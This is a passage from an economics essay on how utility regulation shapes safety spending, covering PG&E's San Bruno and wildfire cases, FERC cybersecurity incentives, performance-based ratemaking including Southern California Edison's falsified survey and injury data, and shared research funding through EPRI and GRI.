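The Averch–Johnson effect is one possible explanation, since regulators in the seven states let utilities earn a return on their pollution controls. But the regulators also granted trackers and price increases that made recovery fairly certain, while owners of plants in restructured markets relied on electricity prices to cover their investment, and many had poor credit ratings. The 2010 result for publicly owned plants suggests that the certainty of recovery mattered, because those plants have no private shareholders to profit from a generous return. In the fullest of the 2005 models, restructured plants were more sensitive to both running and capital costs, as one would expect if owners of regulated plants could pass both on to customers. Earlier studies of sulphur dioxide controls, from when all the plants were regulated, found mixed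 evidence that the rules favoured equipment.

Utilities can fairly cite this as evidence that assured cost recovery gets protective equipment built. But the programme capped total emissions, so each regulated plant that cut its emissions left more permits for others. Fowlie found that a larger share of the permitted pollution came from states where air quality tended to be worse. Her 2005 paper cites an estimate that shifting 11 tons of nitrogen oxide emissions a day from North Carolina to Maryland for ten days could cause about one death. Retrofitting one unit with the most capital-intensive equipment removed about 12 tons a day on average, so differences in how states paid for equipment could affect people's health in other states.

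### PG&E and the San Bruno explosion

On September 9, 2010, a 30-inch gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) ruptured in San Bruno, near San Francisco, according to *Pacific Gas & Electric Pipeline Rupture in San Bruno, CA*, an account by the federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA. The explosion killed eight people, destroyed 38 homes, and led the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to ask whether PG&E had spent the maintenance money that customers had already paid.

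The commission hired Overland Consulting, which produced two audits. The first found that PG&E had diverted tens of millions of dollars from maintaining its transmission pipes, the large lines of the kind that exploded, according to the Consumer Federation of California's *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds*. The second, in 2013, found that between 1999 and 2010 PG&E had failed to use $50 million, a little over $4 million a year, meant for the smaller pipes that take gas to homes and businesses, as Insurance Journal (2013) reported.

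This looks like the $5 million a year in the illustration, but the audits don't show that shareholders kept the money. Overland couldn't say exactly how PG&E had spent it and blamed ineffective executive management, according to Claims Journal (2013). Another part of the company may have used it. PG&E disputed some of the findings and said it had recently spent more on improvements than customers had paid for.

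*Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, testimony by the consultancy Brattle, contradicts the earlier audit more directly. It reports that over 12 years PG&E spent at least as much on gas transmission and storage as the commission had authorised, and it criticises the audit's methods. The audit and Brattle's analysis could both be partly right if PG&E overspent on new equipment and underspent on maintenance, as the incentives in the illustration would lead it to do. To settle the matter, the commission would have needed separate records of authorised and actual spending for each kind of work, which a ring-fenced account would have produced every year. Even then, a shortfall in maintenance spending would not by itself show why this particular pipe burst.

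In April 2015 the commission imposed a $1.6 billion penalty on PG&E, all of it to be paid by the company and its shareholders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California regulators fine PG&E a record $1.6 billion in San Bruno blast* (2015). PG&E had to spend $850 million on improving its gas transmission system, return $400 million to its gas customers, pay $300 million to the state, and put about $50 million towards other safety measures. Most of the $850 million was capital spending that PG&E could not add to its rate base, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *California PUC fines PG&E record $1.4 billion for pipeline violations*. With costs the commission had already disallowed, the total exceeded $2.2 billion.

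If the new equipment had gone into the rate base, the owners would have profited from repairing a system that their own company had neglected. Under the assumptions of the pipeline illustration, $850 million of ordinary capital spending would have earned them extra profit worth about $214 million. Because the penalty kept the equipment out of the rate base, they lost the $850 million instead, before any effect on taxes.

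The $850 million may have bought less than $850 million of additional safety work. According to a later CPUC (2015) document, the commission would apply it to spending authorised in PG&E's gas rate case, which was already under way. To that extent, the penalty shifted the cost of planned work from customers to shareholders. That still punishes the company and may deter others, but it would be a poor permanent way to pay for safety, because a company that cannot recover any of its safety spending will do as little as the law allows.

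### Burying power lines or switching them off faster

PG&E faced a similar choice between spending on equipment and spending on operations to prevent wildfires. It filed for bankruptcy in 2019 after wildfires started by its power lines left it with $30 billion in liabilities. It later planned to bury 10,000 miles of lines, which could cost customers up to $60 billion.

*Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs* (Warner, Callaway and Fowlie, 2025) compares burying power lines with three cheaper measures. "Fast-trip" settings make existing protective equipment more sensitive on dangerous days, so a line switches off quickly when a branch touches it. PG&E can also shut lines off before extreme weather arrives, or clear all vegetation within 12 feet of a line instead of the required four.

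| Measure | Reduction in fires started by vegetation on the line | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Burying lines | Assumed to be 100% | Capital, at $4.3 million a mile in 2020 |
| Fast-trip settings | 82% on high-risk days (range 67% to 90%) | Sudden power cuts, plus some equipment and operating costs |
| Shutting lines off in advance | Assumed to be 100% while the power is off | Planned power cuts |
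| Clearing more vegetation | 48% on high-risk days (range 3% to 73%) | Labour, repeated as plants grow back |

To get the two estimated figures, Warner and colleagues trained a statistical model on fires from 2015 to 2019 to predict each line's daily risk. They then compared lines that PG&E had cleared more thoroughly with other lines of similar predicted risk. Because PG&E switched to fast-trip settings throughout its high-risk areas in 2022, they had to compare each of those lines with its own earlier record on similarly dangerous days. The fast-trip estimate could therefore include the effects of other improvements PG&E made at the same time, although the calculation adjusts for the ones in the table.

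Fast-trip settings cost the least per building saved from fire. Adding advance shut-offs raised the cost, but the combination was still cheaper than burying lines. Clearing more vegetation cost the most, because it has to be repeated and leaves much of the risk in place. So routine labour is not always better value, and a commission that simply favoured operating costs over capital would have chosen badly here.

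Warner and colleagues estimate that if PG&E buried 10,000 miles of power lines, fires from its remaining lines would still destroy about 4,500 buildings over 40 years, with later losses discounted. Fast-trip settings and shut-offs could reduce the risk to the same level with little or no burying. That would save about $30 billion, even after counting the cost of the extra power cuts.

PG&E may still have reason to bury some lines. Fast-trip settings leave about 18% of the ignition risk, and the study's count of buildings leaves out deaths and smoke. The cost of a power cut is also hard to estimate, especially for someone who depends on medical equipment at home. Burying a line protects it from other bad weather too. But once the settings are in use, burying has much less risk left to remove, so each building it saves costs roughly four times as much. Burying the most dangerous lines would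 reduce the most risk per dollar.

The return on capital makes burying power lines more expensive. Lowering PG&E's overall financing rate from 7.5% to 5% in the calculation cut the cost of burying by nearly 20%, or about $1 billion for the 900 miles studied. Warner and colleagues expect generous returns to lead utilities to favour such projects, but they did not test whether the return led PG&E to choose burying. PG&E's behaviour is mixed evidence. It tried fast-trip settings on about half of its high-risk area in 2021 and extended them to the rest the next year, although they gave it little to add to its rate base. PG&E had just gone bankrupt over fires, so it had a strong reason to prevent them by any means that worked quickly. The same motive could also explain its plan to bury lines, since burying comes closest to eliminating the risk.

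### Denying shareholders a return on wildfire spending

California has tried to reduce the profit on this work without making shareholders bear its cost. Assembly Bill 1054, passed in 2019, bars the state's large electric utilities from including their first $5 billion of spending on fire-prevention equipment in their "equity rate base", the investment on which shareholders earn a return. The $5 billion is a combined total, and each company has a share, according to a California Senate analysis. Senate Bill 254 (2025) added another $6 billion for spending approved after January 1, 2026, according to a California Legislature analysis. The new exclusion runs through 2035, Mondaq's *California Enacts New Electric Transmission Financing Programs* reports.

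The 2025 law lets the utilities pay for the excluded equipment with bonds that customers repay through a fixed charge on their bills. If the gas company in the illustration could finance its $300 million replacement this way at 5%, customers would pay $15 million of interest in the first year instead of a $30 million return. Of the $15 million saved, $9 million would come from shareholders' extra profit and $6 million from cheaper finance. The finance would be cheaper because customers have to pay the charge, so they take on risk that investors would otherwise bear. Supporters of the law said that financing the $6 billion this way would save customers $3 billion, according to Lake County News' *California Legislature passes SB 254, landmark electricity affordability legislation*.

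This is a good way to lower bills, but it may do little to change how a utility chooses between burying lines and cheaper measures, because the exclusion covers the first dollars a company spends. Suppose a utility's share of the exclusion is $2 billion and it wants to spend $10 billion. It earns no profit on the first $2 billion, but it still earns the full return on the last mile it buries. PG&E's plan to bury 10,000 miles would cost $28 billion even at the $2.8 million a mile it projected for 2026, far more than the $6 billion exclusion for all the large utilities together.

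The legislature could have weakened utilities' incentive to bury more lines by instead denying the return on spending above a limit. That would discourage useful projects as well as wasteful ones, unless the commission first worked out which lines were worth burying. The 2025 law requires utilities' wildfire plans to estimate the cost of each ignition they avoid, according to Mondaq, which should help the commission decide. Utilities may also come to expect further exclusions, since California has now passed two. If so, the laws could reduce their incentive to build by more than the limits alone would suggest.

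### Federal incentives for cybersecurity

Much cybersecurity spending goes on monitoring, training and subscriptions, which are operating costs. In 2021 Congress told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the successor to the commission in the Hope case, to encourage utilities to spend more on cybersecurity. *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment* (Order 893, 2023) describes the two rewards FERC considered. One was a bonus of two percentage points on shareholders' return for cybersecurity investments. The other let a utility treat operating costs like capital, by recovering them over several years and earning a return on the part not yet recovered.

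FERC dropped the bonus but kept the second reward, a return on security expenses that customers repay over time. Suppose a utility pays $3 million for a year of network monitoring. Normally customers would repay it that year. Under the order, the utility could instead collect $600,000 a year for five years, plus a return on the unpaid balance. At 10%, that return would total $900,000, which is $270,000 more than investors require if the cost of capital is 7%. Because a utility no longer has to buy its own equipment to earn a return on better security, the order narrows the gap between how capital and operating costs are rewarded, much as Ofwat's single allowance did for water companies.

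Ohio's official consumer advocate objected that customers would pay more over time. FERC answered that customers also benefit from paying later. That is true if the return equals what the delay is worth to them, but a return above the cost of capital still leaves them worse off. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, and a group of California parties wanted to limit the treatment to half of each cost. FERC refused because the sums were often so small that halving the reward might leave it with no effect.

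The argument over the bonus was also largely about the size of the sums. FERC had proposed a high percentage because it thought cybersecurity investments were small compared with transmission lines. Opponents pointed to Dominion Energy Virginia, which had state approval to spend $910.3 million over ten years on cyber and physical security and telecommunications. Iowa's regulator warned that the bonus could encourage investment in unneeded technology. For small projects, the bonus would have been worth little. If shareholders financed half of a $3 million equipment purchase, it would have paid $30,000 in the first year. ITC, a group of transmission companies, doubted that the bonus would often justify the cost of applying. Michigan's regulator said the possible losses from a cyberattack were already a much stronger reason to invest.

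Utilities wanted the reward to cover more, and their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, argued that customers would have fewer interruptions if it included continuing costs such as surveillance and maintenance staff. FERC agreed that it could cover labour, training and continuing payments to contractors, provided the spending was new. Commissioner James Danly dissented because he thought the final rule fell short of what Congress had ordered, according to the American Public Power Association. Morgan Lewis' *Why Haven't FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities* (2024) judged that the rule had not yet achieved its main aim by September 2024. A little over a year is a short trial, but given the figures above, probably few utilities had applied.

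Under the order, utilities can also earn the reward only for voluntary spending. A utility that complies early with a new security standard can earn it until the standard becomes mandatory, generally for five years at most. FERC acknowledged that this might tempt the committees that draft standards to allow longer deadlines than necessary, and said it would check that each deadline was reasonable. A utility earning a return on a voluntary precaution also has a small reason to oppose making it mandatory.

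## Tying earnings to safety and reliability targets

A commission can reimburse a company's safety spending without knowing whether it made anyone safer. Under performance-based ratemaking, the commission measures results and raises or lowers the company's earnings accordingly. These schemes often accompany a price cap, because a capped company can profit by letting service get worse. Outages at American utilities lengthened under price caps where the state had set no quality standards.

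### The parts of a scheme

The regulator has to choose a measure, a baseline, a neutral band around the baseline in which no money changes hands, a payment for each unit beyond the band, and a limit on the total payment.

California's commission made these choices for Southern California Edison, an electricity company serving 13 million people, in a scheme that began in 1997. One part covered customer satisfaction, measured as the share of customers who gave one of the two highest marks when an outside firm telephoned them. The baseline was 64%, with a neutral band from 61% to 67%. The company gained or lost $2 million for each percentage point outside the band, up to $10 million a year, according to the CPUC's *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking (PBR), Finding Violations of PBR Standards* (2008). A score of 70% therefore earned $6 million.

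The neutral band keeps the company from gaining or losing money through ordinary luck. Regulators usually set the baseline from the company's own past results, so better results can raise it. In 2002 the commission raised Edison's baseline to 69%, the average of nine years of surveys. A score of 70%, worth $6 million the year before, now earned nothing. A company that expects its targets to rise this way has less reason to improve.

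### Minutes and interruptions

Electricity regulators commonly use two measures of reliability. The System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI) is the number of minutes the average customer spends without power in a year. The System Average Interruption Frequency Index (SAIFI) is the number of times the average customer loses power.

SAIDI = total customer-minutes without power / customers served

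SAIFI = total customer interruptions / customers served

A hypothetical company has a million customers. A storm cuts off 200,000 of them for 90 minutes, a substation fault cuts off 500,000 for an hour, and smaller faults cut off 400,000 for an average of 130 minutes. The total is 100 million customer-minutes and 1.1 million interruptions. Dividing each by the million customers gives a SAIDI of 100 minutes and a SAIFI of 1.1. Faster repairs would lower SAIDI but not SAIFI.

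A utility with one million customers might have a target of 90 minutes without power per customer, with a neutral band of five minutes either side and a penalty of $400,000 for each minute above the band. If its customers average 100 minutes without power, the utility is five minutes above the band and pays $2 million. The penalty rate is equivalent to 40 cents per customer for each minute without power, or $24 an hour.

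The limit on the penalty matters as much as the rate. In the earlier example of tree trimming, a company with a million customers gained $9.5 million a year by stopping the work, and its customers lost $30 million. At 40 cents a minute, that loss equals 75 more minutes without power for each customer. A company that started at its target would be 70 minutes outside the band and owe $28 million. But if the scheme limits penalties to $6 million, the company still gains $3.5 million. A limit protects the company in an unusually bad year, but it should be higher than what the company can save by neglecting the network.

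Outage targets can also conflict with safety. If a company adopted PG&E's fast-trip settings to prevent wildfires and they added ten minutes to the average customer's outages, the company could lose up to $4 million under this scheme for a sensible precaution. Railtrack's delay payments similarly discouraged it from slowing trains. The regulator can exclude safety shut-offs from the count, but the company then has a reason to classify ordinary faults as safety shut-offs and less reason to restore power quickly after a real one.

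### Why accidents make poor targets

Rewarding a company for having no disasters is simpler, but a few years without one are weak evidence that the company is safe. If one company has a 2% chance of a disaster each year and another, which has cut its inspections, has a 4% chance, the first has a 90% chance of going five years without a disaster (0.98⁵) and the second has an 82% chance (0.96⁵). A regulator who initially thought a company was equally likely to be either type would, after five clean years, put the chance that it is the safer one at only 53%. Reaching 75% would take more than 50 clean years.

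A bonus for a clean record would therefore mostly reward luck. If the bonus is $10 million for five years without a disaster, the riskier company's expected bonus is only about $0.9 million less than the safer one's. If the riskier company saves $1 million a year by cutting inspections, it can expect to be about $4.1 million ahead over the five years, leaving aside what a disaster would cost it.

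Regulators therefore use leading indicators, which measure things that happen often and affect the chance of an accident. Examples include inspections completed, leaks repaired, the condition of equipment and the speed of emergency response. All of Britain's gas networks met their annual emergency response targets in 2024–25, according to Ofgem's *Annual Performance Report* (2026).

A company can improve most of these numbers without making anyone safer. An inspector can cover more miles of pipe by checking each mile less carefully. If a gas company has 1,000 leaks, of which 50 are dangerous and slow to fix, it can meet a target of 500 repairs without fixing any of the dangerous ones. Giving dangerous leaks more weight in the target helps, but the company's own staff usually decide which leaks are dangerous.

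### Southern California Edison's false data

Edison's scheme also rewarded employee safety. The measure was the number of injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked (about a year's work for 100 people), including those that needed only first aid. The baseline was 13, based on company records from 1987 to 1993. For 1997 to 2003, Edison claimed $48 million in rewards for customer satisfaction and $35 million for safety.

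Much of the false satisfaction data came from planners, the employees who designed customers' electrical connections. The survey firm drew its sample from Edison's work records, so planners who expected a bad review left out the customer's telephone number, scrambled its digits, or entered a colleague's or relative's number. Meter readers had even more control, because the survey of their work covered only customers for whom they had pressed a particular button. With managers' approval, planners also told customers they hoped for top marks, and gave them flashlights, coffee cups and golf balls printed with slogans about the highest score.

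In March 2003 someone wrote anonymously to a senior vice president that planners were entering false telephone numbers and that managers knew. Edison's auditors concluded that any problems were inadvertent. After a second letter that November, the company hired outside lawyers and reported their initial findings to the commission in March 2004. Its investigation found that at least 36 people in the planners' department had engaged in deliberate misconduct, and that others probably had too.

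Edison argued that the false entries had changed too few surveys to affect its rewards. For example, it found only nine surveys in which an employee's number had replaced a customer's. The CPUC was not persuaded, because scores had risen by 20% to 30% after about half of the experienced planners retired in 1996, while the workload grew and new planners learned on the job. Some of that rise could have come from asking customers for high marks rather than from false entries, but neither would justify a reward for better service.

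The injury figures were wrong for a wider range of reasons. Edison never set up a system to collect every first-aid case. It pointed out that the baseline had the same gap, but the error would largely have cancelled out only if the undercount had stayed constant. Reported first-aid cases fell from 511 in 1997 to 72 in 2002, a year when 185 cases at a single site, Mohave, never reached the company's total. An internal audit also found that Edison had left more than 100 serious injuries out of its 1998 log, and so had reported a decrease of 8% instead of an increase of at least 4%.

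Edison's staff also had reasons not to report injuries, since some earned bonuses that depended on their whole group's injury record. Reporting a sprain could cost colleagues money, and some bonuses grew the longer the group went without an injury. Employees treated themselves, saw their own doctors, or recorded days off as sickness or vacation, and some supervisors encouraged this. These bonuses were a stronger incentive to underreport than the one the regulator had set for the company, which reinforced them.

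In September 2008 the commission ordered Edison to refund $80.7 million, with interest. The refund covered $48 million in rewards Edison had already collected and $32.7 million that customers had paid towards staff bonuses based on the unreliable data. Edison also had to give up $35 million in rewards it had requested and pay a $30 million fine, bringing the total to about $146 million. Edison had offered to refund or give up $49.4 million and pay a $2.5 million fine.

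The commission's staff had also asked for $56 million in penalties under the scheme itself, for poor service and safety. The commission refused because Edison's records were false and it would have had to guess how bad the true results were. Edison therefore avoided penalties that accurate records might have brought.

### Paying nuclear plants for output

While California was developing such schemes, other states were already rewarding utilities for how much their reactors ran. This worried the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the safety of American reactors but not electricity prices. In May 1991 its staff asked the commissioners to approve the final text of a policy statement, *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives*.

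The NRC was particularly concerned about incentives with sharp thresholds, under which a utility that narrowly missed its target had to pay much or all of the cost of replacement power, and about incentives that measured performance over a short period. Either could tempt an operator to keep running a reactor that needed maintenance, hurry repairs, or restart before the plant was ready.

For example, a reactor might be on track to run at 81% of capacity for the year, under a plan that penalizes its owner $20 million if the figure falls below 80%. Shutting down for ten days in December to repair a valve would lower the figure to 78.3% and cost the owner the $20 million. Under a plan that uses a four-year average and a neutral band from 77% to 83%, the same repair would lower the average by about 0.7 points and bring no penalty.

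The NRC favoured averaging performance over three or four years and setting broad neutral bands within which utilities earned no reward or penalty. It also suggested that states consider targets based on the industry's average performance, equal chances of reward and penalty, credit for good years to offset bad ones, and measures that cover a utility's whole system instead of a single reactor. New York already paid on a sliding scale and ignored results near the industry average. North Carolina used long-term averages and didn't automatically penalise a utility that could show it had run its reactors prudently.

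The NRC also objected to basing payments on its own ratings of how well companies ran their plants. It wanted managers to read the criticisms behind a rating and fix the causes, but a company whose earnings depended on the score might look for the quickest way to raise it. The Massachusetts Public Interest Research Group, which had helped negotiate an incentive plan for the Pilgrim reactor, defended the use of performance indicators, saying it had looked for ones that matched the plant's recurring problems and gave early warning of trouble. That is a reasonable way to choose indicators, but managers can still try to improve an indicator without fixing the underlying problem.

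Many utilities wanted the NRC to discourage output incentives unless someone could show that they improved safety, while most of the state commissions that commented said that sensible schemes did no harm. The NRC thought the effect on safety at the time was small. The reactors that utilities later sold to independent owners became no less safe, which suggests that rewarding output is not dangerous in itself. But those owners earned more with each additional hour of operation, so their experience is weak evidence about plans with a yearly threshold.

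### Britain and Hawaii

Britain's energy networks operate under price controls called RIIO ("Revenue = Incentives + Innovation + Outputs"). The current control for local electricity networks runs for five years from 2023 and covers 14 networks in six groups. Ofgem's *Annual report* (2026) gives results for the first two years, including how much each group has reduced the risk from its equipment. At a steady pace, each group would have reached 40% of its five-year risk-reduction target by then.

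| Group | Reward or penalty for outages | All rewards and penalties | Share of asset-risk target delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP Energy Networks | +£4.9 million | +£17.7 million | 28% |
| SP Electricity North West | +£1.3 million | +£11.6 million | 26% |
| UK Power Networks | −£6.3 million | +£43.7 million | 28% |
| National Grid Electricity Distribution | −£14.0 million | +£13.8 million | 36% |
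| Scottish and Southern Electricity Networks | −£18.0 million | −£12.3 million | 30% |
| Northern Powergrid | −£18.7 million | −£17.1 million | 22% |

The outage targets were deliberately hard. The groups' net penalty fell from about £30 million in the first year to £21 million in the second. These figures exclude outages caused by exceptionally severe weather, based on the companies' own calculations until Ofgem completes its assessment. The UK government says Ofgem is reviewing whether the outage scheme is still fit for purpose.

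Outages show how the network performed this year, while asset risk gives some idea of how it may perform later, and the two can diverge. SP Energy Networks had the best outage results but had delivered only 28% of its asset-risk target. Every group expects to catch up by 2028, and several say they planned to do the purchasing first and most of the construction later. Those plans may be sound, but Northern Powergrid had spent £137 million less than its allowance, delivered the least on asset risk, and paid the largest outage penalty. Its underspend is eight times its total net penalty, so the penalties alone would hardly deter it from leaving work undone. Ofgem's power to adjust a company's funding if it misses the asset-risk target matters more.

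Ofgem's table of rewards and penalties does not include safety. The companies set their own safety targets, which makes comparisons difficult but avoids paying them to hide injuries. At National Grid Electricity Distribution, a new safety programme and training for 6,100 staff led to a fivefold increase in reports of near misses and hazards caught in time. These reports probably help managers find hazards, but the company's rate of lost-time injuries was still 0.18, well above its target of 0.10. Under Edison's scheme, reporting more minor injuries would have cost the company money.

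Hawaii sets its main electricity companies' revenue by formula for five years, with separate performance incentives, according to the Hawaii PUC's *Performance-based Regulation (PBR) for the Hawaiian Electric Companies (Docket No. 2018-0088)*. Hawaiian Electric's tariff has four reliability measures, which separate power plant failures from failures of the wires. Maui Electric's *Performance Incentive Mechanism Provision* (2021) states that the targets are based on past performance, with a neutral band around each.

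Hawaiian Electric earned $7.5 million from all its performance incentives in 2025 but expected a net loss from them in 2026, according to Webull's *Hawaiian Electric (HE) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Those totals combine reliability with other goals, so they don't show that outages became worse. One of the other incentives, a reward for getting customers to use at least two of three features of their advanced meters, has had little visible effect. On Oahu, the share who did rose from 0.001% in 2021 to only 0.015% in 2023, and the reward paid nothing in any of those years, the Hawaii PUC (2025) reported. The commission has been evaluating the whole framework since June 2024.

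### When targets work

A target works best for events that happen often. If a network normally has 1,000 independent faults a year, chance will typically move the total by about 30, so a rise to 1,200 almost certainly means that something has changed. But a company that averages four serious fires a year will have seven or more about one year in nine even if its practices stay the same. If the neutral band is wide enough to allow for this variation, the company could also become much less safe without being penalized.

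People whose pay depends on a result should not control the data used to measure it. If they have to supply that data, the regulator can check whether related figures are consistent. Edison reported fewer first-aid cases than serious injuries every year from 1997 to 2002, although minor injuries are normally far more common. Anyone comparing the two totals could have seen the problem in the first year.

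As with costs shifted from an affiliate, taking the money back is not enough to deter false reporting. Edison had claimed $83 million in rewards. Besides those rewards, it lost $62.7 million through the fine and the refunded bonus money. A company that expected the same punishment, and would have earned no reward by reporting honestly, would profit on average from cheating unless its chance of being caught was above 57%.

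For rare disasters, even a well-designed target is a weak substitute for a safety authority that can inspect equipment and order repairs or speed limits before an accident, as the Health and Safety Executive did in the Severn Tunnel.

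## Funding shared safety research through customers' bills

An inspector can order a company to fix a known fault, but someone first has to find out which faults are dangerous. About two decades before the Hatfield crash, British Rail's researchers were studying the kind of crack that broke the rail there. Such research is useful to every company with similar equipment, including those that didn't help fund it, so each company has a reason to let others pay.

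Suppose ten electricity companies run the same type of reactor, and a $10 million study of a safety problem would save each of them $3 million in repairs and lost output. A company that paid for the study alone would lose $7 million, although the ten together would gain $20 million. If they split the cost, each would pay $1 million and come out $2 million ahead. But a company that stayed out while the other nine went ahead would pay nothing and still save $3 million. If the companies competed for customers, paying would be even less attractive, because the study would cut their rivals' costs too.

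If every customer's bill includes a compulsory charge for shared research, no company can save money by staying out. Ordinary rate-of-return regulation also makes joining easier, because a utility can count its dues to a research body as an operating cost and recover them from customers, which leaves little cost to shareholders. American electricity companies relied on dues of this kind, while the gas industry used a surcharge.

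### Dues for electricity research

In the early 1970s the US Senate considered a proposal to tax electricity to fund a federal research programme. The utilities set up the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) as an alternative. It started work in 1973, according to an EPRI memo (1981). By 1981 it had 650 sponsors, with about 70% of the country's generating capacity, and a $270 million programme for 1982. EPRI contracted out the research.

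The *Report of the Committee on Energy Research and Development* (1985), in the Energy Law Journal, explains that members paid in proportion to the electricity they sold. According to Rezendes's *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998), a private utility could also earn a return on a research project if its state commission put the project in the rate base.

Some of the research dealt with hazards that many utilities shared. They had to check as many as 35 million transformers for PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, and about 20,000 transformers leaked every year. EPRI sponsored new instruments to measure the contamination, and by 1984 utilities could screen transformer oil with a simple field kit. EPRI also worked on the risk that cold emergency cooling water could enlarge existing cracks in a hot reactor vessel. Groups of plant owners paid separately for EPRI to manage research on cracked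 pipes, corroded steam generators and nuclear safety analysis, which had become more urgent after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

Utilities outside EPRI could use much of this for free, because EPRI gave technical information to the public on request. Many utilities joined anyway, probably in large part because their customers repaid the dues.

### A surcharge on gas

The gas industry set up the Gas Research Institute (GRI) in 1976, during a gas shortage. From 1978 to 1992, interstate pipelines that belonged to GRI funded it by adding the same charge to every unit of gas they carried, according to FERC's *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997). In 1985 the charge was 1.25 cents per thousand cubic feet, to cover a budget of $132.7 million. A household that used 80,000 cubic feet that year would have paid $1.

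Every year GRI submitted its budget and a five-year plan to FERC, which could approve them in advance. State commissions then had to accept the charge as a reasonable cost of buying gas. Advance approval removed the risk of being unable to recover costs, which companies faced when they explored new technology or supplies by themselves. In 1984 FERC refused to let one pipeline company recover $12.7 million it had spent on three abandoned supply projects. FERC conceded that the company had acted prudently, but considered the projects too speculative to charge to customers.

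FERC found it hard to judge the research itself. In 1984 its staff said GRI's planned growth to $206 million a year was excessive, but the commissioners approved the plan. One of them, Charles Stalon, said at the time that "regulatory agencies are not designed to make good decisions on research funding". He pointed out that regulatory hearings set opposing parties against each other and put the burden of proof on the applicant. This process works for past costs such as last year's wages, but nobody can prove in advance what a research project will find.

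Opponents also went to court over who benefited from the research. In 1981 a federal appeals court ruled against Colorado's utility commission and allowed research on furnaces and water heaters to be funded through customers' bills, because efficient appliances save gas and help keep prices down. The same court was stricter in 1989, when a group of industrial gas users brought a case. It told FERC to weigh whether successful research would benefit the classes of customers who were paying for it, which gave industrial customers such as fertiliser factories stronger grounds to question charges for home furnace research.

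### How competition wore the surcharge away

In the late 1980s, competition began to make the surcharge hard to collect. In a hypothetical example, a pipeline can charge at most 50 cents per thousand cubic feet plus the 1.25-cent surcharge, but a factory that could burn oil instead will pay only 45 cents in total. Under the original rules, the pipeline would still owe GRI its full yearly share, so its shareholders would bear the cost of the discount. Two pipelines resigned from GRI for this reason, and GRI feared that others would follow.

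A 1993 settlement let pipelines count any discount against the surcharge first. All of the factory's 45 cents then went to the pipeline and GRI got nothing, while a household with no alternative still paid the full 51.25 cents. California's utility commission challenged the arrangement, but the appeals court upheld it in 1994 as a reasonable way to keep GRI going.

By 1997 FERC thought voluntary funding was failing. William Hogan, a professor who sat on GRI's board, had told it that companies would not pay for benefits they could get free. FERC proposed a compulsory charge, with no discounts, on all gas in interstate pipelines. The charge would fund only "core" research with widely spread benefits, such as basic, safety and environmental research. GRI put the cost of such projects at $90 million that year. Companies could pay voluntarily for research that mainly helped their own part of the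 industry.

Opposition forced a compromise. Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement* (1998) reports that the industry would provide $164 million in 1998, $132 million in 1999 and $98 million in 2000. Funding would then fall to at most $70 million in 2001 and $60 million a year from 2002 to 2004, all for core research. The surcharge would end after 2004.

GRI's successor, the Gas Technology Institute, nevertheless asked for a new surcharge to raise $48 million a year from 2005. In its *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004), FERC held that the 1998 agreement bound the new institute too. FERC had also come to think that research paid for through the market would serve consumers better than compulsory funding, with the "acrimony" of its yearly applications. It noted that the institute was already obtaining about $42 million a year.

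That was about a quarter of the industry's funding for GRI in 1998. The drop fits Hogan's argument, but it would also have happened if companies simply thought the research was not worth its cost. GRI found in its yearly evaluations that many beneficial projects lacked funding, though it had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

### Research after electricity markets opened

Electricity research shrank once utilities expected to compete. *Federal Research* (1996), a report by Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), described the early cuts, and Rezendes, a GAO director, summarised them for a House subcommittee two years later. Utilities' research spending fell by about a third between 1993 and 1996, to $476 million, and their contributions to EPRI fell from $424 million in 1994 to $300 million in 1996 (all in 1995 dollars). Of the 80 companies GAO contacted, 12 left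 EPRI, and most of the others stayed but paid less.

Research managers told the auditors that their companies were cutting costs to prepare for competition, and now favoured projects that would soon let them lower prices and research they could keep to themselves. In a competitive market, the utility in the earlier example can no longer count on customers to repay its $1 million, and a rival may use the results to undercut it.

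Sanyal and Cohen (2009), in *Powering Progress*, studied utilities' research spending from 1990 to 2000 and found that it fell by 78.6% in total after restructuring. Firms made large cuts when restructuring began, or even when they only expected it. Spending recovered once the new rules became clear, then fell again when states passed restructuring laws. Fabrizio and colleagues found similar timing in power plants' cuts to staff and other costs.

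The federal government did not fill the gap, because Congress was trying to cut spending in general. The Department of Energy's funding for electricity research fell by about 30% between 1995 and 1998, after adjusting for inflation.

None of these totals lists safety research separately. The closest evidence is on environmental research, which also benefits the public more than the company that pays for it. In *The effect of deregulation on environmental research by electric utilities* (Sanyal, 2007), deregulation is associated with a 40% fall in spending on environmental research, although restructuring had no significant effect of its own.

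Research spending can fall without knowledge falling as much. Some of the lost spending may have been wasteful, since customers were repaying it. Jamasb and Pollitt find that research productivity and innovation appear to have improved at both utilities and their suppliers after electricity reforms. They also find a lasting decline in basic research, which they fear may hold back radical innovation in the long run. Both findings make sense if competition improves the research a company can profit from but reduces funding for research it has to share. But competition does not explain all of the shift towards quick results, since EPRI had already moved away from long-term work by 1981.

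Some research managers and EPRI officials suggested a charge on all electricity entering the transmission grid, which no supplier could avoid. Several states considering deregulation also proposed surcharges for research in the public interest.

### Who chose the research

Customers paid for most of this research but had little say in it. The EPRI Journal (1978) praised an advisory structure that gave the industry "direct access and strict accountability". About 450 industry representatives regularly reviewed EPRI's priorities. A 25-member advisory council, which included seven state utility commissioners, looked after the public's interests but could only comment.

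Engineers who run power stations are well placed to spot technical problems, but their influence meant that EPRI did not study the industry's finances, management or institutions. Its remit would therefore not have covered a question like the one that arose at Railtrack, about whether the payment rules discouraged managers from slowing trains over worn track.

Gas customers could at least object when FERC reviewed GRI's budget. The 1998 settlement also reserved a third of the board's seats for consumers and the public interest, but by then the surcharge had only a few years left.

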